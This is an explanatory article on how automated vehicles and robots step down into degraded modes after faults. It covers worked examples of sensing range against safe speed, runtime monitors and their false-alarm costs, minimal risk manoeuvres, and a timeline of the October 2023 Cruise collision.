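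The scores are invented for demonstration, so they are of little use for judging any real sensor. But the full model shows that a designer could easily miss a weakness by checking only the car as a whole. Its imaginary car has eight sensors, and the car as a whole met every requirement after every fault. When Ferreira and Fallahi checked each direction separately, it failed in six cases. The worst was measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog after the radars had failed, a weakness that good coverage to the rear had hidden.

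### From sensing range to speed, and from speed to roads

Sensors and actuators (the parts that control the vehicle's motion, such as brakes) set the main limits on how a vehicle can operate, according to *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024). The stopping-distance formula from the previous section converts these limits into a maximum speed.

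Suppose the evidence shows that a car reliably detects obstacles up to 50 m ahead. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², it can stop within that distance from about 18 m/s (65 km/h). If its long-range lidar fails and the remaining sensors have an assured range of only 20 m, the highest safe speed drops to about 11 m/s (39 km/h). The range falls by 60 percent but the speed by only 40 percent, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

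Wet roads make the limits tighter. If rain halves the braking the car can count on, the speeds become:

| Assured sensing range | Braking of 4 m/s² | Braking of 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 65 km/h | 47 km/h |
| 20 m | 39 km/h | 29 km/h |

These figures assume a stationary obstacle. On a lane too narrow for two cars to pass, an oncoming car needs room to stop as well. If each car gets half of the 20 m, the limit on a dry road falls to about 7 m/s (26 km/h).

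A car limited to 39 km/h can use streets with a 30 km/h limit. On a 50 km/h street it would be a nuisance, though probably an acceptable one. Its designers would normally rule out an 80 km/h road, because traffic would come up behind the car at about twice its speed.

Junctions can be a problem even on slow streets. If the fault also cuts the car's sensor range to the sides from 50 m to 20 m, its warning of a vehicle crossing at 50 km/h falls from 3.6 seconds to 1.4. Approaching the junction more slowly doesn't lengthen that warning. The mode may therefore have to exclude junctions where cross traffic doesn't have to stop.

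The roads usable in a degraded mode also have to connect. HORIBA MIRA distinguishes the ODD from the target operating domain, the specific place where an operator will run the vehicle. If the only way back to the depot is an 80 km/h road, a car in a 39 km/h mode will be confined to a few residential streets until someone retrieves it.

### Getting safely into the mode

A car that suddenly loses sensing range is going too fast for its new mode. Suppose the range drops from 50 m to 20 m while the car is travelling at 18 m/s. If it brakes at 4 m/s² after the usual half-second delay, it slows to 11 m/s within about 35 m. It had already checked that stretch of road before the lidar failed, so it shouldn't meet a stationary obstacle there.

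Slowing more gently, at 2 m/s², takes about 62 m. An obstacle that was 55 m away when the lidar failed, just out of range, would come into view while the car was still travelling at about 15 m/s. Even with immediate hard braking, the car would need 28 m to stop but would have only 20 m.

So in this example the gentle transition is unsafe, although both modes are safe on their own. Braking hard is also dangerous, because a driver close behind may not react in time. The designers could lower the car's normal speed, or fit a second long-range sensor that only has to work while the car slows down.

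A transition that works in the design may also fail on a particular road. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) compares the fallback that designers claim with the fallback that test evidence supports in a given place. It grades both from T0 (a seamless switch to full backup) to T3 (no usable fallback). For example, designers might claim that a truck can reliably move to the shoulder (T1), while tests on roads with blocked shoulders support only an uncertain move that may end with the truck stopped in its lane (T2).

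If the gap is one class, the designers have to qualify the claim, test further or remove those roads from the ODD. If the gap is two or more classes, the claim is invalid for those conditions unless they change the design or the ODD. With each grade, they have to report how long the system took to detect the fault, how long it took to start the manoeuvre, where the vehicle stopped and how uncertain the success rate is. These requirements seem useful, but the classes have no fixed numerical thresholds, so two companies could grade the same truck differently.

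### Contracts for a cascade of modes

A vehicle with several modes needs rules for choosing the next one. In *Assuring Degradation Cascades of Car Platoons via Contracts*, Sljivo, Gallina and Kaiser rank the modes from best to worst in what they call a degradation cascade. When something fails, the vehicle drops to the best mode its remaining parts can support.

A cascade needs safety requirements of the form "if X is impossible, do Y", because the ordinary form, "the system shall do X", gives little guidance when X is impossible. Sljivo and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that normally keeps the car within half a metre of the lane's centre. If it can't find the lane markings, it positions the car by the surrounding vehicles and urgently asks the driver to take over.

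Designers can write the requirements for each mode as assumption–guarantee contracts, in which a component guarantees a behaviour as long as certain assumptions hold. A strong contract must hold wherever the component is used. A weak contract adds assumptions, and its guarantee applies only while those hold too, so each mode can have its own weak contract.

Their main case is a platoon, a convoy of cars that follow each other closely with the help of radio, which they built from model cars at one-eighth scale. The cascade for a following car runs like this:

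| Mode | What the car relies on | Gap to the car in front |
|---|---|---|
| Platoon | Radio from the leader and the car in front | Close |
| Cooperative cruise control | Radio from the car in front | Medium |
| Adaptive cruise control | Its own distance sensor | Far |
| Manual driving | A person | Up to the person |
| Failed | Whatever lets it slow to a standstill | None set |

The gap has to grow because the follower reacts later without a radio warning. If two cars travelling at the same speed brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by that speed multiplied by the follower's delay. Suppose they are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and must stay at least 2 m apart. If a radio warning lets the follower react in 0.2 seconds, it needs a gap of 7 m. If it has to detect the braking with its own sensor, and that takes 1 second, it needs 27 m.

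The platoon contract would then guarantee that a 7 m gap never shrinks below 2 m, assuming that radio messages arrive within 0.2 seconds and that the car in front brakes no harder than the follower can. When the radio fails, the first assumption no longer holds, and the car has to fall back on the contract for adaptive cruise control.

But the cars are still 7 m apart. If the follower drops back at 2 m/s, it needs ten seconds to open the gap to 27 m, and if the car in front brakes hard during that time, the two could crash. Sljivo and colleagues count this interval as a hazardous state, even though the software has no separate mode for it. Designers have to estimate how often it will occur and how long it will last.

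For every mode, the safety case has to show that the vehicle is safe when nothing has failed. For each combination of failures, it also has to show that the right trigger causes the step-down and that the next mode is safe with those failures present. The number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable, because any car in the platoon can fail in any mode and so can the radio link. Sljivo and colleagues therefore set aside multiple failures at first. This is reasonable, but a finished safety case would have to cover them, especially where one cause can disable several parts.

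### Shrinking the ODD while driving

Another approach is to keep a description of the ODD in the vehicle and shrink it when something fails. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) calls the reduced ODD a restricted operational domain. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes how health monitors report the state of each subsystem and a manager derives the resulting restrictions. A separate monitor checks whether the vehicle is inside the restricted domain, and a supervisor chooses a response, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

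In the example above, losing the long-range lidar on a dry day would remove from the car's domain all roads where 39 km/h is too slow. A car on a residential street would still be inside its domain and could continue, but on an 80 km/h road it would be outside, and the supervisor would have to get it off the road or stop it. A fixed rule such as "stop whenever the lidar fails" would end the residential trip unnecessarily.

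Colwell's thesis on the method, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, reports a proof of concept on the University of Waterloo's research vehicle. This shows that engineers can build such a system, but it gives little evidence of how often the health monitors would miss a fault. The approach also responds only to faults, so it probably wouldn't have kept California's driverless taxis out of construction closures.

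Restricting the roads isn't enough, because a car on a permitted road can still attempt something it is no longer able to do safely. Nolte and colleagues want the software that plans the car's movements to take its remaining abilities into account. They start from everything the car was designed to do, and keep only the actions that pass two tests:

allowed actions = actions the surroundings permit ∩ actions the car's remaining abilities permit

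The symbol ∩ means that an action has to be in both sets. If the next lane is empty but the car can no longer see behind it, the surroundings permit a lane change but the car's abilities don't, so the planner can't choose it.

The same loss can matter a great deal for one manoeuvre and hardly at all for another. Nolte and colleagues describe a car going straight across a junction with no view to the rear. It can still see every road leading into the junction, and a cyclist beside it, so the fault barely affects its trip. A car that can't see to its left is much worse off because it can't tell whether anything is coming from that side.

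Nolte and colleagues criticise designs in which a supervisor can switch between a normal and a degraded channel but can't influence the normal channel's decisions. In such a design, the planner could keep proposing lane changes that the supervisor has to block. They would still keep the separate fallback, because planning decisions can take seconds and some errors need a much faster response.

All this assumes that the car has accurate information about its own abilities. Diagnostics may not show, for example, how well worn brakes will work on a wet road. Nolte and colleagues mention a proposal by Philip Koopman and others that the car should occasionally perform a manoeuvre to test what it can still do.

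### Certificates with conditions

Schneider and Trapp developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for systems whose parts may first connect during operation. A ConSert contains several guarantees instead of the single fixed claim in a conventional certificate, and each guarantee depends on certain demands being met at the time.

According to *Digital Dependability Identities* (2021), safety experts or an authorised body still check the whole argument in advance, including the evidence for every guarantee. The certificate then goes into the system in machine-readable form. In operation, the computer only has to check which demands are met at that moment.

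The earlier table of speeds can serve as an example. Suppose the camera's certificate guarantees detection at 50 m in daylight with a clean lens, at 20 m at dusk with a clean lens, and nothing otherwise. The braking system guarantees 4 m/s² on a dry road and 2 m/s² on a wet one. The driving function's own certificate requires a certain sensing range and braking rate and, when these are met, guarantees safe driving up to a certain speed. At dusk on a dry road, the camera and brakes guarantee 20 m and 4 m/s², so the driving function may go up to 39 km/h. If rain starts, the limit falls to 29 km/h. If mud covers the lens, the camera guarantees nothing, so the driving function can't guarantee anything either.

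*Overture*, an introduction to the method from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, applies it to factories, where operators regroup machines from time to time. When they do, software first combines the machines' certificates to check that the group can in principle work together safely. Monitors then gather evidence from each machine, along with the guarantees that other machines offer. A machine whose demands are met may be able to give its neighbours further guarantees.

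This approach is attractive because nobody has to certify every possible group in advance, but its weak point is the evidence collected during operation. A sensor can check whether the camera's lens is clean, but a clean lens doesn't prove that the software will recognise a closed lane. If a camera wrongly guarantees 50 m, the driving function will calculate a speed that is too high.

### How much backup hardware does a mode need?

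The cascade determines how much hardware the vehicle has to carry. A car that must finish its trip after a sensor fault needs more backup hardware than one that only has to stop. Ferreira and Fallahi therefore argue that designers should choose the hardware and the response to each fault together, for the conditions in the ODD.

They tested the idea on their imaginary car by removing one sensor at a time and counting the new cases in which it could no longer sense well enough in some direction. There were 292 cases when the car had to drive on after sensor faults and 73, or 75 percent fewer, when every sensor fault led to a stop. The number fell partly because they require only 50 percent of normal perception for a stop, compared with 70 percent for driving on.

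Letting the car stop doesn't necessarily allow designers to remove most of the backup sensors. The rear camera was the only part Ferreira and Fallahi could remove on its own without breaking a requirement, and only under some of the policies they tried. They found more options by reorienting a sensor or having one sensor do the work of two. Their best design cut the lifetime cost by about 5.5 percent.

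That saving leaves out the cost of towing, abandoned trips and vehicles out of service, which could easily exceed what a cheaper lidar saves. All the model's inputs are invented, so the 75 percent is best read as showing that the response to a fault can greatly affect what hardware is needed. A company would need measurements from its own sensors to know how much.

### Remote driving and the lost connection

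A car at the edge of its ODD can also request help from a person. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) starts from a driverless car that reaches a construction site it can't handle. A remote operator guides it through over a mobile network, but the connection fails halfway. The automated driving system would normally bring the car to a safe stop, but it wasn't designed to operate in this kind of place.

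Operators usually deal with this by allowing remote driving only where the network is good. Brettin and colleagues, one of whom works for the remote-driving company Vay, think no network can be reliable enough for the safety argument to depend on it. They would allow remote operation only if the vehicle can carry out an emergency manoeuvre without a connection, and they suggest a dedicated onboard system for this.

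In one example, the automated driving system can handle an 80 km/h highway in dry weather but not in rain. A remote operator can take over when it rains, because the vehicle can still come to a low-risk stop without help. Neither arrangement works in snow, so an authority could permit the service in summer and refuse it in winter.

The restricted domain that Colwell and colleagues proposed depends on what still works after a fault, whereas here the emergency manoeuvre limits where the vehicle may go before anything has failed. This resembles the aviation rule that a recovery function must be available wherever the unproven controller operates.

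An obvious objection is that the proposal removes much of the appeal of remote operation. Companies want remote operators for the places the automated system can't manage, and those may also be the places where an emergency manoeuvre is hardest. Brettin and colleagues concede that the dedicated system would in effect be a Level 4 system, one that handles its own fallback without a driver's help. But finding a way to stop in a work zone is easier than driving through one, so automated stopping may be feasible in some places where automated driving isn't yet.

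### Many modes or few?

With more modes, a vehicle can keep more of its service after a fault. A single degraded mode has to be set for the worst combination in the table of speeds, a 20 m range on a wet road, which limits the car to 29 km/h. A car with all its sensors working would then drive at 29 km/h in rain when it could safely do 47 km/h. With a mode for each combination, the car could always drive as fast as was safe.

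The drawback of adding modes is that the number of transitions grows faster than the number of modes. If a vehicle can switch directly from any mode to any other, three modes have 6 possible transitions, six have 30 and ten have 90. The number of possible causes grows even faster. Six abilities that can each be present or lost give 64 combinations, and partial losses add more. Developers have to argue that each transition is safe and then test it, often for a mode that a fleet will seldom use.

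More modes also make confusion more likely. A remote operator has to know what the car can still do before giving it an instruction. Parts of the software can use inconsistent values too, for instance if the planner still uses a 50 m range after the speed limiter has switched to 20 m.

Designers can keep some of the benefit of having many modes while using fewer modes and transitions. They can forbid most direct transitions, so that the vehicle only steps down through a fixed sequence of modes. They can also assign several faults to one mode and apply the strictest limit that any of them requires. Finally, they can vary a number within a mode, such as the top speed, instead of creating a new mode for every value, but they still have to show that the vehicle is safe across the whole range of values and while the number is changing.

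It seems sensible to begin with a few coarse modes and add another only where it would prevent a large loss of service. If a fleet spends hundreds of hours a month on wet roads with its sensors intact, a 47 km/h mode is probably worth the extra testing. If a lidar fails on a wet road twice a year, the company can have the car stop and send someone to collect it.

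## How does a system decide to step down, and when may it return?

A vehicle with several modes needs a monitor to decide when to switch between them. The monitor can track the health of the vehicle's components, the boundary of its ODD, or the reliability of its perception and decisions.

Component health is usually the easiest to check, because engineers know how a working part behaves. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues give the example of a sensor that should update 20 times a second and has probably malfunctioned if the rate drops to 10. A sensor that has lost its calibration is harder to catch, since it may send wrong data at the right rate. Health can also decline gradually. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots, recommends watching for signs such as repeated replanning or a worsening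 grip, even if no single event counts as a failure.

The monitor has to detect the ODD boundary from what the vehicle can measure. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a car whose ODD sets a maximum rain intensity. The car treats the limit as reached when its automatic wipers switch to rapid. This is acceptable because the wipers switch at a lower rain intensity than the ODD's maximum, though the car will sometimes step down in rain it could have handled.

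A system can monitor its own perception by looking for inputs that differ from its training data, or for signs of error in a learned model's internal activity and outputs. Both methods are much less reliable than counting a sensor's updates.

### Why a system's own mistakes are hard to detect

A perception monitor has no correct answer to check the model's output against. If a car had a reliable way to detect a closed lane, it would use that method to drive. The model's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, because neural networks often assign very high confidence to wrong outputs.

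Unfamiliarity is also a poor predictor of a network's errors, because a network can get an unusual image right and an ordinary one wrong. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to spot unfamiliar inputs were relatively bad at predicting a model's errors.

A monitor built from data can also have the same gaps as the model it watches. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a test of 54 simulated driving scenarios. The car finished all 54 safely with perfect perception, but with learned perception it hit the car in front or left its lane in 45. Adding a run-time correction, based on a model of how wrong the perception could be, prevented the failure in 33 of the 45 and did no harm in the other 9 scenarios. In the remaining 12, the perception errors fell outside the error model, which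 the researchers had built from data.

The same problem may have contributed to crashes on real roads. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a report by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system. Tesla had added software to detect when conditions degraded FSD's performance and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, that software missed common conditions that impaired visibility, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In some of the crashes, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

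In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver and disengage, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. The delays matter because a car at 108 km/h travels 30 m every second. NHTSA's investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

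### How many errors does a monitor catch?

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how much monitors help a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They trained the network on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. By their strict standard for locating the runway, it was wrong on 20 percent of the test images.

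They tried three monitors. The position monitor checked whether the aircraft was on a permitted approach path. The image monitor compared brightness, saturation and two other properties with those of the training images. The network monitor compared the network's internal features with those it had produced during correct detections. Converted into miss rates and false alarm rates, the results were:

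| Monitor | Wrong detections missed | Correct detections rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 77% | 20% |
| Image | 80% | 19% |
| Network | 80% | 8% |
| All three together | 52% | 39% |

With all three monitors, the share of images on which an error got through fell from 20.2 percent to 10.5 percent, mostly because the network was used less. The network was still wrong on 18 percent of the images that the monitors accepted, so an accepted detection was hardly more trustworthy than before.

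The position monitor rejected 23 percent of the wrong detections and 20 percent of the correct ones, which is little better than rejecting images at random. But the monitor is meant to keep the network within its design conditions, and the network can still fail there. Dario and colleagues also chose simple monitors to illustrate their classification, so better ones may exist. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

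They then corrupted the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82 percent of them, and the network monitor missed 94 percent of those errors. This monitor relies on the network's internal features, which the noise had also disturbed. The image monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. Under a moderate "frosted" blur, it missed 85 percent of the errors, presumably because this blur barely changes the four properties it measures.

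### A thousand false alarms for each real one

The false alarm rate matters so much because real dangers are rare. Suppose a car needs to step down once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor trips falsely once in 10 hours. In 10,000 hours, the car will step down about 1,000 times because of false alarms and once because of a real danger. Yet the monitor is very accurate by most standards. If it runs ten times a second, it makes 360,000 checks in 10 hours and gets only one wrong.

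A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day would make about 1,000 needless step-downs a day. If each one takes a car out of service for 15 minutes, the fleet loses 250 hours of service a day, or 2.5 percent. If rides last half an hour, about one ride in 20 will include a needless step-down.

Roughly one in 1,000 alerts would indicate a real danger, so the staff who review them would probably start to dismiss them. The company would also have a strong reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

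False alarms can make driving more dangerous. Suppose that ignoring a real danger leads to a crash half the time, and that the monitor catches every danger. The monitor then prevents one crash in 20,000 hours, during which the car steps down about 2,000 times. If more than one in 2,000 step-downs causes an equally bad crash, the car would be safer without the monitor. Stopping can be dangerous. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports two fatal collisions involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged, though Tesla has redacted the reasons.

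Designers can trade one kind of error for the other by changing the threshold at which the monitor trips. Suppose a sensitive setting catches 95 percent of real dangers and trips falsely every 10 hours, while a reluctant one catches 70 percent and trips falsely every 1,000 hours. With the same assumptions as before, no monitor at all would mean 50 crashes per million hours. The two settings would give:

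| Risk of a crash from each step-down | Sensitive: crashes per million hours | Reluctant: crashes per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 15 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 23 | 15 |

The best threshold depends on how dangerous the fallback is. The monitor can be sensitive if the car only has to slow down a little, but if the car has to stop on a freeway, the designers may do better to accept a less sensitive one that misses more dangers.

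A monitor can also reduce false alarms by ignoring perception errors that don't affect safety. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that not every misperception is hazardous. A car that mistakes a parked van for a parked lorry can usually drive on. But the monitor then has to judge the situation as well as the perception, and that judgement can be wrong too.

### Is an alarm worth acting on?

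In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether acting on a monitor's alarms helped. They used simulated robot arms controlled by learned models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They saved the simulation's state at many points and replayed it from there, comparing what happened when the robot carried on with what happened when it attempted a scripted recovery. They ran 128,340 such replays and calculated how much would be lost by a third option, which was to stop, reset and start again.

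One monitor raised an alarm when the robot's hand had hardly moved for a while. It caught 88 percent of failures and interrupted 7.25 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded. But stopping and resetting at every alarm gave a worse overall result than never intervening.

The reason is easiest to see with 1,000 attempts, counting every cost in resets:

- About 137 attempts fail. The monitor catches about 121 of them and cuts each one short, which saves time worth about 11 resets in all.
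- About 863 attempts would succeed. The monitor interrupts about 63 of them, and each interruption costs a reset and a fresh attempt, or about 78 resets in all.

The monitor could interrupt at most about 1 percent of the successful attempts and still break even. If it recognised every failure at the start, the limit would still be a false alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3 percent in the two main test conditions.

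These percentages don't apply to cars. Every failure in the experiment was a robot running out of time, so catching one saved only time. When a failure could kill someone, many more false alarms are worth accepting. The experiment still shows that ordinary accuracy scores can be misleading. Across several monitors and test sets, the usual measures of detection and timing were favourable in 61 of 75 cases, but none of the 15 cost comparisons favoured a monitor over never intervening. The monitors did better where failures were more common. In three of six tests with deliberately weakened robots, one monitor did better than never intervening.

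A better fallback can make the same alarm more useful. Of 66 failures in one condition, only 14 had any point at which carrying on still offered a reasonable chance of success. Adding the scripted recovery as an option raised that number to 34. Using that recovery instead of a reset also cut the overhead of intervening by a factor of 3 to 13. But in one weakened condition, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 out of 51 to 43.

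The false alarm rate can also change when conditions do. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set one monitor's threshold to give a false alarm rate of 5 percent on one dataset, and the same threshold gave 26.5 percent on another. A company that sets its threshold on data from one city should therefore measure the rate again in the next city.

### Leaving the operating context

Since no monitor is perfect, a vehicle will sometimes be outside its ODD while still driving itself. SACE, the University of York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, devotes a stage of the safety case to this. It requires developers to support three claims:

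1. The system is aware when it is leaving its ODD.
2. It has a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe outside.
3. It stays safe while crossing the boundary in either direction.

For the first claim, developers examine four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching from outside, and re-entering. In each, they ask what would happen if the system recognised the boundary too early, too late, mistakenly or not at all, or if it kept its conclusion for too long or not long enough. They must then show that they have dealt with every case that could be hazardous. Testing can only sample the possibilities and may not be enough when the boundary is complex, so SACE also suggests simulation and analysis.

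The second claim requires a minimum-risk strategy, which depends on the system and on where it is. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can rise. A car can't change extreme weather, so its designers need another strategy. A drone blown out to sea should not carry out its usual landing, because it would come down in water. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can enter a "safe mode", in which it points its solar panels at the sun and listens for commands. Developers have to justify the strategy and then verify that the system carries it out.

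To support the claim about crossings, developers list every possible change between the four states of being inside or outside the ODD with the autonomous functions on or off. Some changes should never happen, such as switching the autonomous functions on while outside. Others can be unsafe if they happen at the wrong time. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that can steer itself only where the channel is wide enough. It could keep control for too long as the channel narrows, or hand over in a wide stretch when the crew isn't ready.

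SACE is useful because it makes developers plan for when their assumptions fail. But it gives no maximum acceptable rate of missed exits, and Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that developers can analyse only the features of the outside world that they can imagine. Construction closures were easy to imagine, so California's driverless taxis would have fallen short on the first claim instead.

### Returning to nominal mode

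*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that, after stepping down, a robot resume only once the problem has been resolved and its authority to operate has been renewed.

How easily a system can confirm that the problem is resolved depends on the cause. If the car slowed down for rain, it can check whether the rain has stopped. If a lidar failed and then started working again, a quiet period proves less than one might think. Suppose the fault is still there and recurs at random, on average every 10 minutes. The chance of seeing no fault for *t* minutes is then

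chance of a quiet period = e^(−t/10)

This gives 37 percent for 10 minutes and 5 percent for 30 minutes. A car that returned to full speed after 10 quiet minutes would therefore often still have a faulty lidar. A self-test, a repair or an inspection would usually be better evidence.

Perception errors are the most difficult cause of a step-down to handle. After a car misreads a work zone and gets clear of it, its perception may seem normal again, but nothing has been fixed, and it may make the same mistake at the next one. It may make sense to let the car return to normal driving but keep it away from known work zones.

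The conditions for return also need to guard against rapid switching between modes. Suppose a car needs to see at least 50 m ahead in nominal mode, and drifting fog makes its estimated range swing between 45 m and 55 m. With a single threshold at 50 m, the car would change mode at every swing, and each change brings the transition risks described earlier. The designers could instead have it step down at 50 m and return only after the range has stayed above 60 m for two minutes. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. Hawkins and colleagues suggest setting the hysteresis so that the system leaves nominal mode early, and possibly requiring the system to stay out for a minimum period.

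The delay before a system returns to normal operation should depend on how dangerous the degraded mode is, as well as on how likely the problem is to come back. A longer delay isn't always safer, since a car that crawls along a fast road for ten minutes after the fog has cleared may be a hazard to the traffic behind it.

An automatic return to nominal mode that the designers approved in advance seems sufficient after a shower, but it makes more sense to require a person's approval after an unexplained fault. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends limiting the number of automatic recovery attempts, since repeated attempts can add wear, delay and work for the staff. For instance, a car that has returned to nominal mode and stepped down again three times in an hour could stay in the degraded mode until someone inspects it. If a regulator imposed the restriction, only the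 regulator can lift it.

### Can a system check its own certification?

Fisher and colleagues proposed in 2018 that an autonomous system should keep checking whether it is still within the limits under which an authority certified it. They call this self-certification, although the system only checks whether the authority's certification still applies.

The system would need a safety model, which contains the assumptions and limits from the certification documents, and a self model, which describes its components and what they can currently do. A decision-making program compares the two and chooses whether to continue, work around a problem or stop. The conditional certificates described in the previous section work similarly.

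Their example is a drone that must report its flight status to the ground at least once a second. The self model defines a working antenna as follows:

antenna works ⇔ drone can send AND drone can receive

When the health monitor reports that a drone's antenna is damaged, the safety monitor infers that the drone cannot transmit and has therefore violated the reporting requirement. The program then looks for another way to continue safely. If it finds none, the drone makes an emergency landing.

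But the monitor's conclusion doesn't follow from the definition. An antenna that can send but not receive also counts as not working, and a drone with that fault could still report its status. Fisher and colleagues allow for this at the next step, when the program assesses how serious the failure is. Without that step, the drone might land unnecessarily. This small slip shows how easily a hand-written model can produce a false alarm. A real safety case would need far more rules than this model has.

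A bigger problem is that many assumptions in a safety case are hard to check from inside the vehicle. A driverless taxi's safety case might include these:

| Assumption | Can the car check it while driving? |
|---|---|
| The lidar updates 20 times a second | Yes, by counting |
| The rain is below the limit | Roughly, by using the wipers or another proxy |
| The car recognises closed lanes | Only if something else tells it about the closures it missed |
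| Dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours | No, because one car cannot drive enough hours |

Self-certification could catch a car that carries on after its lidar has slowed down or the rain has become too heavy, but not one that fails to notice a closed lane. A company could check the last two assumptions better by collecting data from its whole fleet and comparing it with records of closures and crashes.

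Fisher and colleagues present an architecture and a worked example rather than an experiment, so there are no error rates to judge the architecture by. They expect engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because safety cases are long, informal documents that would be hard for software to interpret. They don't cover how a system returns to a certified state after a failure. If a drone landed because one of its assumptions no longer held, someone else would have to decide when it could fly again.

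## When is stopping unsafe?

Most of the fallbacks described so far stop the vehicle if all else fails. Designers who rely on this assume that a stopped vehicle is safe. A stationary car can't run anyone over, but other traffic can hit it, and it can block an ambulance. A car can also hurt someone on its way to a better stopping place.

### Kinds of stop

ISO 23793-1 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2024) covers the minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings a vehicle to its MRC. The manoeuvre should stop the vehicle in the safest achievable way, which may not be the quickest. It may break traffic rules, for instance by ending in a lane where stopping is illegal. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the ADS may not return to normal driving on its own.

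A simulation study from Keio University, *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), lists the standard's three types of manoeuvre. Each successive type leaves the car in a better place but demands more of it:

| Type | What the car does | What it has to perceive |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes without steering | Obstacles ahead |
| In-lane stop | Brakes and steers to stay in its lane | Obstacles ahead and the lane's edges |
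| Road-shoulder stop | Changes lanes to get out of traffic | All of that, plus traffic in the next lane and a clear shoulder |

A car park or other safe area away from the road has no separate type, but a designer could still have a car go to one if it can drive that far.

A car usually tries to stop on the shoulder first, and stops in its lane if it can't get there. It generally avoids switching from a simple manoeuvre to a harder one. A broken sensor can rule out the better options from the start. In the Keio analysis, losing the camera that detects lane markings makes it risky to change lanes and even to stay in one. The Keio design handles blind spots by assuming that they contain other vehicles and checking whether a manoeuvre would hit them. It reduced the risk of collision in three simulated highway scenarios, which is encouraging, but three scenarios are far too few to show how often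 it would fail.

### Why researchers want a hierarchy

A system can degrade in many ways, so *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of MRCs rather than a single one. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, summarise how researchers propose to judge whether an MRC is acceptable. It depends on how often vehicles resort to it, how risky the position is, and how quickly someone resolves the situation. Roughly,

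crashes while stopped = number of stops × crash risk per minute in that place × minutes stopped

If a car stopped in a lane of a fast road has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit each minute, and a crew takes 20 minutes to remove it, the risk is about 2 percent per stop. If the chance on the shoulder is 1 in 100,000 per minute and the crew takes an hour, the risk is 0.06 percent. The lane stop is then about 33 times as dangerous. A designer might therefore accept shoulder stops for fairly common faults and reserve lane stops for rare faults that leave no alternative.

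Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, used a hierarchy like this. An engineering report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator lists its five degraded states:

| State | What the car can still do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carry on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Finish the trip under tighter limits, then return for repair |
| 3 | Pull over to a safe place at the side of the road |
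| 4 | Slow down gradually on a secondary driving system, steering clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Stop quickly in its lane |

This order makes sense when a car has correctly diagnosed its fault. Cruise's cars used a separate procedure to select a stop after a collision, and that procedure selected a poor one in October 2023.

### The Cruise collision

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light turned green, both drove across Market Street. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane when the Nissan hit her without braking.

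Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find out what its car did next. Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the car's recordings, counting from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at about 19 mph (30 km/h) |
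| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again |
| 5.8 s | It detects a mismatch between its wheel speeds |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

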